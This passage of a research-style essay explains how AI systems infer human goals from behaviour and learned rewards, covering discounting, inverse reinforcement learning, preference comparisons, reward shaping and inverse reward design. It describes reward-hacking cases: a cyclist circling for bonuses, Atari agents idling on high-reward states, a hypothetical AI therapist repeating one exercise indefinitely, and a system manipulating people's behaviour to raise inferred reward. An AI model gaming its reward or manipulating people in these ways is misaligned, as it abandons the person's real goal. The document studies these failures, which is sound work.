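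| Delays | Hyperbolic: 6 | Hyperbolic: 10 | Exponential, γ = 0.9: 6 | Exponential, γ = 0.9: 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 7 steps | 1.0 | 1.25 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 2 and 4 steps | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| 0 and 2 steps | 6.0 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 8.1 |

From a distance, the hyperbolic discounter prefers the reward of 10 to the reward of 6, which arrives two steps earlier. She becomes indifferent two steps before the 6 arrives, and she takes the 6 once it is available. The exponential discounter never switches, because the wait before the 6 arrives shrinks both rewards by the same factor, so only the two-step gap between them affects her preference. With γ = 0.9, the 10 is always worth 1.35 times as much as the 6. A more impatient exponential discounter, with γ = 0.7, would prefer the 6 from every distance.

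*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying the membership gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and enjoying the results at the step after that gives 30. At the start, a hyperbolic discounter values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she buys the membership. Once she has it, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home at 0, so she goes home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that always rules out such reversals.

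An algorithm that assumes exponential discounting has to treat either her purchase or her trip home as a mistake. Hyperbolic discounting can explain both choices, but Skalse and Abate prove that observing such a person generally still doesn't reveal enough about her rewards to identify the optimal policy. It also isn't obvious what "optimal" should mean for her, since her preferences when she bought the membership conflict with her preferences at the gym, and the mathematics doesn't determine which should count.

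### Walkers who pass the doughnut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that infers preferences from choices and allows for present bias. Their simulated walkers cross a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but the route passes a doughnut shop and she ends up eating doughnuts. She is *naive*, meaning that she doesn't expect to weigh her options differently along the way. Beth has similar preferences but is *sophisticated*, meaning that she predicts this change. She takes a longer route that avoids the shop and reaches the café.

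The program compares many possible walkers. They differ in how much they like each restaurant, what they believe is open, how steeply they discount, how randomly they act, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or not present-biased at all. For each walker, it calculates how likely the observed route would be and raises or lowers that walker's probability accordingly. If Alice knows what is open, her route has two main explanations. She may act very randomly, or she may be naive and like the café more than the doughnuts, since she set off towards it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts.

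Evans and colleagues then gave the program three trips by a single walker, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. A model without present bias infers that the walker prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. Their program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% also thought the walker preferred the café.

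These numbers are close, but the first is one program's confidence and the second is the share of people who gave a particular answer. With 50 judges, 54% is also statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The people were guessing too, so the program's agreement with them shows that it reasons somewhat as people do, but doesn't show that either is right about anyone's real preferences.

The other experiments show how much the judges relied on background information. When 120 people knew that the walker had chosen the café before and had accurate beliefs, they rated temptation as the best explanation of both routes. When 71 others had no such information and wrote their own explanations, they more often suggested that the walker had false beliefs or simply preferred that restaurant. Someone might take the long route because they were heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it had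 closed. The program also ranked those explanations above temptation. An assistant meeting the student for the first time has similarly little background information, so a few choices give it only weak evidence of a lapse.

### Plans that fail

People also miss their goals because planning is hard. The student might spend an evening rewriting a function that was never the problem, and an algorithm that assumes people plan well could treat this as evidence that she didn't want the program to work. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who plan only a limited distance ahead. Its simulated planner explores a limited, partly random number of possible moves, follows the most promising partial plan, and makes a new one when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The inference program keeps many hypotheses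 about the planner's goal and current plan, extends them as new moves arrive, and drops those that no longer match the moves.

One test is a maze with three gems, locked doors, and keys that each work once. In one run, a player who wants the blue gem uses its first key on a door that brings it closer, then gets stuck because it needed to collect two other keys first. The program still infers that the player wanted the blue gem. In another run, the player turns back to fetch a key it had missed. A standard method, which assumes perfect planning and random slips in action, continues to rate the yellow gem as the most likely goal after the player turns back, because it treats undoing a step as a fairly likely slip. Across ten runs, six of them inefficient or failed, the program's guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with those of eight human observers, compared with 0.51 for the standard method.

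The pilot study was small, with eight observers. Somewhat better evidence comes from runs by five real people, where the program had to identify the goal three-quarters of the way through. It ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in a task where players stack lettered blocks to spell a word.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the program a list of between three and twenty possible goals in each task. They point out that real goals are unlimited in number and that many serve other goals. The list matters because an observer who knows that the player wants one of three gems already has most of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say it needs. Someone drawing up a list for the student would have to decide in advance whether "pass with as little work as possible" belongs on it.

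### What a wrong assumption costs

Every behavioural model is wrong to some degree, so it matters how sensitive conclusions about the person are to errors in the model. Skalse and Abate found that the optimality assumption tolerates no error. Boltzmann rationality does better. An algorithm that assumes it will still learn what is best for a person as long as, in every situation, the best action is the one they take most often. A strongly present-biased person breaks this condition. If the student copies on eight evenings out of ten and the hints are better for her by her own standards, the algorithm will wrongly infer that copying is better for her.

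Under all three standard models, any mistake about the discount factor or about what actions lead to can result in inferring the wrong goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how large the resulting errors can be. Their scale runs from 0, where two reward functions rank every course of action in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They could not guarantee an error below 0.5 for any mistake about the discount factor, however small. An unrelated reward function would score about 0.5.

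An invented example shows how this happens. The student can take the solution, worth 7 to her, or work through hints tonight and collect a reward tomorrow. An algorithm that assumes γ = 0.9 concludes from her choices that the hints are worth 8 in total. Two of the many reward functions that give this total are:

| | Tonight | Tomorrow | Total, γ = 0.9 | Total, γ = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild dislike of hints | −1 | 10 | 8 | 7.9 |
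| Extreme dislike of hints | −91 | 110 | 8 | 6.9 |

The algorithm can't tell these apart. If her real discount factor is 0.89, the extreme version ranks the hints below the solution, even though she was choosing the hints all along.

The example also shows why the result is less alarming than it sounds. It is a worst case that depends on allowing an evening of homework to be worth −91. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out implausible rewards could prevent some of these failures, as long as this doesn't also rule out the person's real rewards. They also found that a wrong value of β doesn't harm the ranking. They describe experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors, but improving the models reduced them. Better psychology is therefore useful, though no amount of it guarantees success.

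Nearly all of this work treats the person's way of choosing as fixed, although people are often still learning. Someone may try several genres of film before discovering that they like thrillers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer that watches such a person from the start. It first assumes only that the person's average shortfall, compared with the best choice in hindsight, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as the person by assuming that the person's latest choice is best. But it can't reliably learn *how much* better one option is than another, which it would need to weigh learning against sleep. Recovering those amounts requires a stronger assumption, that the person chooses Boltzmann-rationally and that their estimates converge on the truth. The observer can then infer the amounts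 from how often the person picks each option.

Both assumptions require the person to improve with experience. A student who copies every week until the exam doesn't improve, at least when measured against her own goal, so these guarantees don't cover her.

### From known values to unknown ones

Even a perfect reading of someone's choices would cover only the choices they have faced. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of a scorpion in the bedroom. He has never had the chance to run away from one, so his behaviour contains no evidence that he would mind. Recommendation services such as Spotify fill such gaps with data from other people. De Font-Reaulx thinks this will fail where a preference depends on someone's personal circumstances, and that it can't work for events that have never happened.

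His solution is to infer values from other values. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because the cousin presumably cares about staying healthy. In his formula, the value of an outcome is its worth in itself plus its effect on the chances of other things the person cares about, weighted by how much they matter to that person. Suppose catching flu is worth −10 to someone, and she believes a vaccination would cut her risk from 20% to 8%. Being vaccinated is then worth −0.8 − (−2) = 1.2 to her, even if she has never thought about it. If she believed she was immune, it would be worth nothing. By the same reasoning, an assistant that knows the student wants to pass could predict that she will value practising on paper once she hears that the exam is on paper.

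De Font-Reaulx argues that standard inverse reinforcement learning infers how much people value things but not why. For example, it might treat being vaccinated as rewarding in itself and infer nothing about flu.

The method extends what an observer already knows, so that knowledge has to be correct. If someone gets vaccinated because her employer requires it, an algorithm that inferred a fear of flu would go on to make a string of wrong predictions. The experiments in which rats kept working for a cue after its reward had lost its value suggest another difficulty, which is that people too may keep valuing a means after it stops serving its original end. De Font-Reaulx himself raises the problem of false beliefs. If a man values smoking only because he thinks it is harmless, the formula correctly predicts that he wants a cigarette, but it doesn't settle whether an AI system should help him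 get one.

### Can shared knowledge fill the gap?

People routinely infer each other's goals without getting stuck on anti-rational explanations. One could therefore reasonably reply to Armstrong and Mindermann that the missing assumptions are already available in what humans know about one another and in what people say they want. Armstrong and Mindermann accept part of this, noting that people's judgements of each other often agree, which would be impossible without shared assumptions beyond simplicity. A language model trained on human writing has probably learned many of the same assumptions, because that writing contains an enormous number of explanations of why people do things.

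Stated intentions help too, but the same argument applies to them. Saying "I want to learn to program" is also behaviour, and a planner that ignores all rewards could produce that sentence as easily as a click. To use the sentence as evidence, the observer has to assume that people usually mean what they say. This mild assumption is enough to rule out the anti-rational student, but it helps less when words and actions conflict, because some stated goals are mostly for show.

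Shared assumptions are also weakest in the cases where inferring a goal most depends on them. Nearly everyone would agree that the student isn't trying to fail, but they might disagree about whether her copying is a lapse or a sensible choice by someone who only needs the grade. Evans's judges split almost evenly on a similar question about doughnuts. Armstrong and Mindermann cite further evidence of disagreement. In one study, American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a well-known choice problem was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A language model that learned from human judgements would presumably learn these disagreements as well.

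Some behaviour is better evidence of a person's goals than what they say. Beth's detour takes extra time and makes little sense unless she expects to be tempted and wants to avoid it. The student who asked the teachers not to offer "the option to be lazy" was trying to do something similar. Requests like this are good evidence that a person regards the later choice as a mistake. They don't establish that the earlier judgement should take priority, since people also make plans that are too strict and are right to abandon them.

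Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confident play, that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, and the call fits both. Knowing whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob would show which reward she was pursuing, as long as the observer could tell what her thoughts referred to. For an assistant, the nearest equivalent is to ask the student why she wants the solution. Answering takes her a few seconds and distinguishes between explanations that might still be indistinguishable after a hundred more clicks.

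The case for asking people about their goals is stronger when a system has more power to act. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system which maximises an inferred reward can get more of it by changing the person's behaviour, even by taking control away from someone it models as irrational. They mention manipulative advertising as a mild version that may already exist, in which a system shows people effective adverts, records that they buy the product, and infers that they must really like it.

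## When steps toward a goal are rewarded as if they were the goal

Suppose the assistant asks the student why she wants the solution, and she says she wants to be able to program by the exam. To train the assistant toward that goal, a developer has to turn it into rewards for particular events, such as a hint, a finished exercise or an evening's work. Some goals can't be turned into such rewards. Others can, but the result may come long after the events that decide it, as it does with the exam, so developers are tempted to reward whatever usually leads to a pass. How much harm this does depends on how they do it.

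### Can rewards express any goal?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that anything people mean by a goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for this to be true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They prove that a reward that depends only on the latest step can express those preferences if, and only if, five conditions hold:

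- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: a preference for A over B survives when a coin toss might replace either of them with the same third option.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor, which depends only on that step.

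The first four conditions are the standard ones for rational choice under uncertainty. They already guarantee a kind of reward, the change in overall utility that each step brings, but calculating it may require remembering everything that came before. The fifth condition makes it possible to calculate the reward without that history. The factor in this condition is the discount factor, which may vary from step to step.

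Ordinary goals can break these conditions. Someone who can't rank learning against sleep breaks completeness, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out more generally that a reward function can't represent goals that people find incomparable. Some goals with a limit break independence. Suppose the student wants to learn as much as possible while averaging at least seven hours of sleep. Plan A gives her 3 units of learning and 7 hours of sleep, and plan B gives her 5 units and 6 hours. She prefers A, because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether she follows her plan or takes the night off, with 9 hours of sleep and no learning. Plan A then averages 1.5 units and 8 hours, and plan B averages 2.5 units and 7.5 hours. Both meet the limit, so she prefers B. Bowling and colleagues show the same reversal in a small decision problem. One could reply that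 hardly anyone means such a limit literally as an average, and that a penalty for short nights would work well enough for her.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample with only two situations and two actions. The agent should take a different action in each situation, but it doesn't matter which action goes with which. Suppose the assistant alternates between lessons on loops and lessons on functions. The student wants explanations for one topic and quizzes for the other, and doesn't mind which way round. If "explain loops, quiz functions" and "quiz loops, explain functions" are both among the best policies, then explaining and quizzing must both be best choices in lessons on loops. The same is true for functions. Explaining both topics must then be just as good, which isn't what the student wanted.

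A developer can easily fix this by letting the reward depend on what the assistant did in the previous lesson. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient way to check whether a suitable reward function exists and find one if it does. However, they prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but none that works in both. A developer who doesn't know where people will use a system may therefore be unable to express even a fairly simple goal as a reward function.

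The failure that bears most directly on wants and goals comes from combining them. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that likes both play and work. Play is worth 0.5 on the day and loses half its value for each day of delay. Work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth. Adding the two gives these totals:

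| Plan | Total value, seen from today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

Today, playing is worth 0.5 and working 0.3. But seen from today, working tomorrow is worth 0.27 and playing tomorrow only 0.25, so the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow on. The next day it makes the same comparison and plays again. It therefore plays every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

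In the gym example, the reversal came from hyperbolic discounting. Here each interest discounts exponentially, which never produces reversals by itself, but adding two interests with different discount factors does. Pitis proves that the problem is general. If the objectives can have different discount factors and each has some influence, no combined preference can meet three requirements at once: satisfy the standard conditions for rational choice, stay consistent with earlier plans, and rank two options equally whenever every objective does.

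Pitis proposes having the agent also track one number per objective, so that it can account for having already played. An assistant that combined the student's enjoyment tonight with her exam result would need something similar, or it might put off the hard work every evening. The drawback is that the agent must then follow the plan made on the first day on every later day. A developer could instead apply the same discount factor to both objectives, but that would mean deciding for the student how much her future enjoyment matters.

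### Paying for progress

Abel and colleagues note that a reward can define a task and can also supply "bread crumbs" that help a system learn the task faster. If the exam result were the only reward, the assistant would get a single number after two weeks and very little information about which explanations had helped. Developers therefore often add bonuses for progress, which is called *reward shaping*.

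In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a target and gave it a bonus for moving closer. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point, because part of every circle led toward the target and so earned the bonus again. This account comes from Klassen's (2016) slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper about which bonuses are safe. Some later accounts say the bicycle circled the target.

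In an example with invented numbers, the cyclist starts two steps from a target worth 30, and γ is 0.9. It can ride straight there, or ride one step closer and one step back forever.

| Rewards | Return from riding straight | Return from going back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 27 | 0 |
| Target, plus 10 for every step closer | 46 | 52.6 |
| Target, plus a potential-based bonus | 27 | 0 |

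The bonus in the last row follows the rule that Ng, Harada and Russell proposed in the 1999 paper. The designer first gives every state s a *potential*, Φ(s), which can be any number but usually reflects how promising the state is. Moving from s to a new state s′ then earns a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole ride, the discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

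The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the one in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the one in the third, and so on. Only −Φ(s₀) and a term for the last state remain. The last term is zero if the designer sets the potential to zero wherever the task ends. If the task never ends, the term shrinks toward zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The cyclist can't change −Φ(s₀), because it depends only on where the cyclist starts. Every ride from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the added rewards don't change which ride is best.

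In the table, the potential is 10 at the point one step from the target and 0 everywhere else. Reaching that point earns 9. Leaving it in either direction loses 10, which is worth 9 after one step of discounting. Ng, Harada and Russell also prove a converse, that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them all, can make the wrong behaviour optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

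A well-chosen potential can greatly reduce the planning an agent has to do. Ng and colleagues describe the value function as a particularly good choice. In the first table of the student example, with γ = 0.9, the best possible return from the start of the evening was 10.09. The value afterwards was 10.1 if she had worked through hints and 1.9 if she had copied the solution. With these values as potentials, giving hints earns the original reward of 1 plus a bonus of 0.9 × 10.1 − 10.09 = −1, for a total of 0. Giving the solution earns 4 + 0.9 × 1.9 − 10.09 = −4.38, so even an assistant that considered only tonight's reward would now choose hints.

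But the designer must already know the value function. Nobody has a formula for how an evening of hints affects an exam two weeks later, so developers usually ask people to judge the behaviour instead.

### What people compare when they choose

The usual method shows people two short clips of behaviour, asks which they prefer, and fits rewards to the answers with the logistic (Bradley–Terry) formula. The formula compares the clips' scores but does not specify what the scores measure, and there are three main proposals. The *partial return* is the sum of the rewards in the clip. *Regret* is how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour, so a clip with less regret scores higher. The *bootstrapped return* is the partial return plus the rewards the person expects to follow the clip.

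With the student's numbers, and clips that show only tonight's session, the proposals give:

| Account | Score for the solution | Score for hints | Chance of preferring hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 4 | 1 | 5% |
| Regret (with a minus sign) | −4.38 | 0 | 99% |
| Bootstrapped return | 5.71 | 10.09 | 99% |

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) report in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that nearly all recent work had assumed partial return, which they find implausible. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall but ends before the crash, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

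To test this, Knox and colleagues had people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compare clips of a delivery van moving on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and most moves cost a small amount. Participants learned the rules by driving the van, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

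They scored each model by its average prediction error, on a scale where guessing 50% every time gives 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57, which means the partial-return model typically gave about 54% probability to the choice a person made, and the regret model about 57%. Regret was a modest improvement, and both models left most of the variation unexplained. The more convincing result is that people looked beyond the end of the clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, they still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed, with a rank correlation of about 0.3.

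The choice of model also affected how well the van learned to drive. When Knox and colleagues fitted rewards to small batches of these preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model. With large batches, both models led to near-optimal driving every time, though the regret model usually did slightly better. The researchers had selected a second round of clips specifically to help the partial-return model. Without those clips, that model led to worse driving than moving at random.

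One reason is that comparing partial returns can't reveal a constant added to every reward. Suppose the van gets a reward of -1 per step until it reaches its destination. Adding 2 to every reward makes that +1, so the van should now keep driving forever. But the change adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so comparing them can't reveal it. A tutor trained on such comparisons could similarly end up with an arbitrary preference for finishing a course or for never finishing it.

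Knox's data can't show whether people use regret or bootstrapped return, since both take the future into account. The two differ when people have false beliefs. Suppose the student thinks that copying a solution teaches her as much as working through hints. She then values copying at 4 + 0.9 × 10.1 = 13.09 and hints at 10.09, so she will usually choose the solution. If an algorithm assumes that she chose by regret and knows how learning works, it can attribute the choice only to her rewards, such as a strong dislike of hints. If it assumes that she chose by bootstrapped return, it estimates her rewards and her expectations separately, so it can attribute the choice to a mistaken expectation.

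*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) tested this in a simulation. Two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One wrongly believed the robot could leave through one wall and come back through the opposite one, so the two often disagreed about which clip was better. The algorithm recovered the same goal from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to get its typical error down to a tenth of the range of rewards. That is a lot for 25 squares, and the simulated people followed the bootstrapped-return model exactly. The algorithm learned faster when both clips ended on the same square, because the person's expectations about the future then cancelled out.

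The algorithm is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that observation alone can't separate what people want from how they choose. Besides using observations, it assumes that people add up rewards and expectations in a particular way, which is the sort of extra assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary.

### When expected future reward counts as reward now

If people look ahead when they compare clips and the algorithm assumes they don't, it can mistake the means to a goal for the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) opens with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, eating vegetables is what the paper calls a terminal goal, and an assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes the taste but wants to be healthy, eating them is an instrumental goal, and the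 assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

They prove that a common way of learning rewards can lose this distinction completely. Suppose each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state, one leading to state x and the other to state y. Someone who judges by bootstrapped return gives the steps these scores:

- reward at the start + value of x
- reward at the start + value of y

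The rewards at the start are equal, so the person's choice depends only on the difference between the two values. The algorithm assumes partial return, so it attributes the same choice to the difference between the *rewards* of x and y. With enough comparisons to link all the states, the reward it learns for each state is that state's value plus a constant. Alice's vegetables get a high reward because of the health she expects from them, but the algorithm doesn't learn that health was the reason. With longer clips, it learns some mixture of reward and value.

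This can be disastrous, even though states with a high value are usually on the way to something good. Marklund and colleagues show this with a three-state example. An agent spends most of its time in a *common state* with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an *intermediate state*, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the *goal*, which has a large reward M. After the goal, it returns to the common state.

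Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns −1 + 100 = 99 over 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. An agent that reaches the intermediate state and stays there earns −1 per step, which is the worst possible average.

Now suppose that the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1:

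| Rewards used in training | Common | Intermediate | Goal | Average from moving on | Average from staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0 | −1 | 100 | 0.97 | −1 |
| Intermediate state wrongly gets 5 | 0 | 5 | 100 | 1.03 | 5 |
| Values in place of rewards | 0 | 97.1 | 99.0 | 1.92 | 97.1 |

Staying in the intermediate state now appears to earn 5 per step, while moving on appears to earn about 1. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step. The goal still has by far the highest learned reward, but the agent can collect it only about once in 102 steps, compared with 5 on every step for staying.

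An error smaller than 5 can also cause the failure. In an example where the goal is worth 100, a reward above about 0.99 for the intermediate state is enough, which is an error of about 2. Marklund and colleagues define *conflation* as a learned reward that mixes the true reward with the value function. With these numbers, a mixture containing 2% value falls just short of producing the failure, and one containing 3% produces it. They prove that any fixed share of value, however small, leads to the worst outcome if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach.

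In the last row of the table, the algorithm learns from one-step comparisons. The intermediate state is worth almost as much as the goal, because the agent is certain to reach the goal on the next step if it moves on. This value accurately measures how good it is to *arrive* in the intermediate state, but it is wrong as a reward for every step the agent spends there.

### Why the same judgements can help or harm

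Ng, Harada and Russell's bonuses use the same information safely because they reward changes in value instead of the value itself. In the three-state example, a bonus equal to the change in value would be 97.1 for entering the intermediate state, zero for staying there, and −99.0 for going from the goal back to the common state. The bonuses add up to zero over a full cycle, so moving on from the intermediate state remains the best policy.

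Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, reach a more reassuring conclusion than Marklund and colleagues. They assume that people judge clips by regret and that the algorithm again treats these judgements as if they were based on partial return. The algorithm then learns the *advantage* of each action, which is how much worse the action is than the best one available. In the intermediate state, moving on has an advantage of 0 and staying has an advantage of −1.97, so an agent that treats these numbers as rewards will move on. When the potential is the value function, Ng and colleagues' method gives the same numbers in this example, plus 0.97 for every step. The extra 0.97 doesn't change the best policy because the agent never stops. For the student's evening, their method gave the exact advantages, 0 for hints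 and −4.38 for the solution.

The two papers therefore agree that people look ahead, and that an algorithm which ignores this learns something other than the reward. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the algorithm learns a number for each state the agent reaches, so the agent can collect that number again by staying there. In Knox and colleagues' model, it learns a number for each action instead, and a needless action never earns more than zero.

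That guarantee holds only if the algorithm learns the advantages exactly. With errors, the learned numbers can add up to a positive total over a loop of actions that returns the agent to where it started, which gives the agent a reason never to finish. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations in 90 small grid worlds and compared treating the learned numbers as rewards to picking the action with the highest number. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the best loop's total correctly predicted which method would do better. Including clips of what happens after a task ends, where every reward is zero, brought the learned numbers closer to true advantages but didn't eliminate the bias toward or against finishing.

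Picking the action with the highest score amounts to setting γ to 0. Knox and colleagues point out that developers had effectively trained ChatGPT and several other language models this way, treating each reply as a complete task even in the middle of a conversation. The researchers call this choice unexplained but note that it works remarkably well, and they suggest that the learned scores are really advantages. If the people comparing the replies have already considered what each one will lead to, the chatbot doesn't need to look further ahead.

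The three-state example supports this even when the learned numbers are values. A system in the intermediate state that considers only its next step compares 97.1 for staying with 99.0 for the goal, so it moves to the goal. A farsighted system with the same numbers adds up many steps of 97.1 and stays. Any γ above about 0.02 is enough to make it stay. Giving a system a longer horizon can therefore make it worse at serving a person's goal if its rewards already include that person's expectations about the future. A longer horizon helped in the first table of the student example because each reward covered only its own evening.

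The same arithmetic applies to a language model that earns a score for each step of its reasoning. Suppose the score is the estimated chance that the reasoning will end in the right answer, and that this chance is 0.5 before the model starts. A two-step solution with scores of 0.6 and 1 earns 1.6 in total. Ten steps of rambling that each score 0.6 earn 6, although they never reach an answer. If the developer instead rewards the change in the score at each step, the solution earns 0.5 and the rambling earns 0.1.

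### How far the result extends

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable to small errors in the reward. It must have high-reward states that the agent can't visit often, and high-value states that the agent can visit often but whose true reward is well below average. If the agent could return to the goal as easily as to the intermediate state, these errors would matter much less.

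The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* has both properties. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and others, who trained agents to play Atari games with rewards learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. Completing the level ended the game, so the agent could collect that reward only once. The agent also received learned reward on the top rung of the ladder, and it stayed there indefinitely. An agent playing *Private Eye* similarly moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding, collecting learned reward without catching him. But it sometimes jumped and missed, which suggests that near misses were also rewarded. Marklund and colleagues consider rewarding near misses a separate problem from conflation.

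These examples come from games that researchers chose for other purposes, and they don't show how common the problem is. The theorem about small amounts of conflation covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general version to future work. They also say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems, since a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of the true reward and the value function. The people in their model know the true value of every state, which real people don't. Their agent also runs forever and maximizes only its long-run average reward, so a system with short tasks or a low discount factor gains less from waiting around.

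Their most realistic example is a hypothetical AI therapist that treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, such as a patient who keeps washing his hands. In exposure therapy, a therapist triggers the urge and asks the patient to resist it, at first for perhaps a minute, then for longer. Suppose a developer trains the AI therapist with a reward learned from professionals' choices between transcripts of sessions. The professionals value a minute of resistance because it leads to recovery, but the learned reward may count it as good in itself. The AI therapist can get no more reward from a patient who recovers and stops coming, so it may get the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever.

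A responsible company would notice that patients weren't recovering and change the reward. Marklund and colleagues accept this, but they expect the system might then settle on another intermediate step, which would need its own fix. This problem is more serious when the final outcome is harder for the company to see. The company can check whether a therapist's patients recover, or how the student does on the exam after two weeks. But if someone wants to become a better programmer over several years, the company may have little except intermediate steps to check.

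## The learned reward as a stand-in for an unknown objective

When a company can't check a long-term goal directly, any reward it trains on will probably omit or misrepresent part of that goal. How much this matters depends on how the system uses the reward. Most systems treat the reward as the target and maximize it as far as they can. A system can instead treat it as evidence about a target that remains uncertain, much as Wentworth and Lorell treat feelings of reward as evidence about a person's values.

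### Reading a reward in context

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops the evidence approach with the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for getting there quickly and staying off the grass. The reward works well on her test map, but then the robot meets lava, which Alice never thought about. If the robot maximises the reward she wrote, it takes the shortest route, straight through the lava.

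*Inverse reward design* starts from the assumption that Alice is likely to write a particular reward to the extent that it produces good behaviour, by her own true standards, in the environment she had in mind. Each candidate for her true reward is a list of weights w, one for each feature of a route, such as steps taken or grass crossed. The probability of a candidate, given the reward she wrote, is

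P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the candidate's prior probability. φ is the average amount of each feature in the robot's behaviour on the test map, so w·φ is how good that behaviour would be if w were the true reward. As in Boltzmann rationality, β measures how reliably Alice picks a good reward. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ′) over every reward she could have written, where φ′ is the feature averages for the behaviour that reward would have produced. Dividing by Z(w) stops the formula from favouring candidates just because they rate all behaviour highly.

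The test map has no lava, so the amount of lava in φ is zero whatever reward Alice writes. The weight on lava therefore doesn't affect w·φ or Z(w), and the robot is as unsure about lava after seeing her reward as it was before. Suppose that reaching the target adds 20 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes 6 steps and crosses one patch of unfamiliar ground, and the detour takes 10 steps.

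| What the unfamiliar ground is | Probability | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 90% | 14 | 10 |
| Lava (−50) | 5% | −36 | 10 |
| Gold (+50) | 5% | 64 | 10 |
| Average | | 14 | 10 |
| Worst case | | −36 | 10 |

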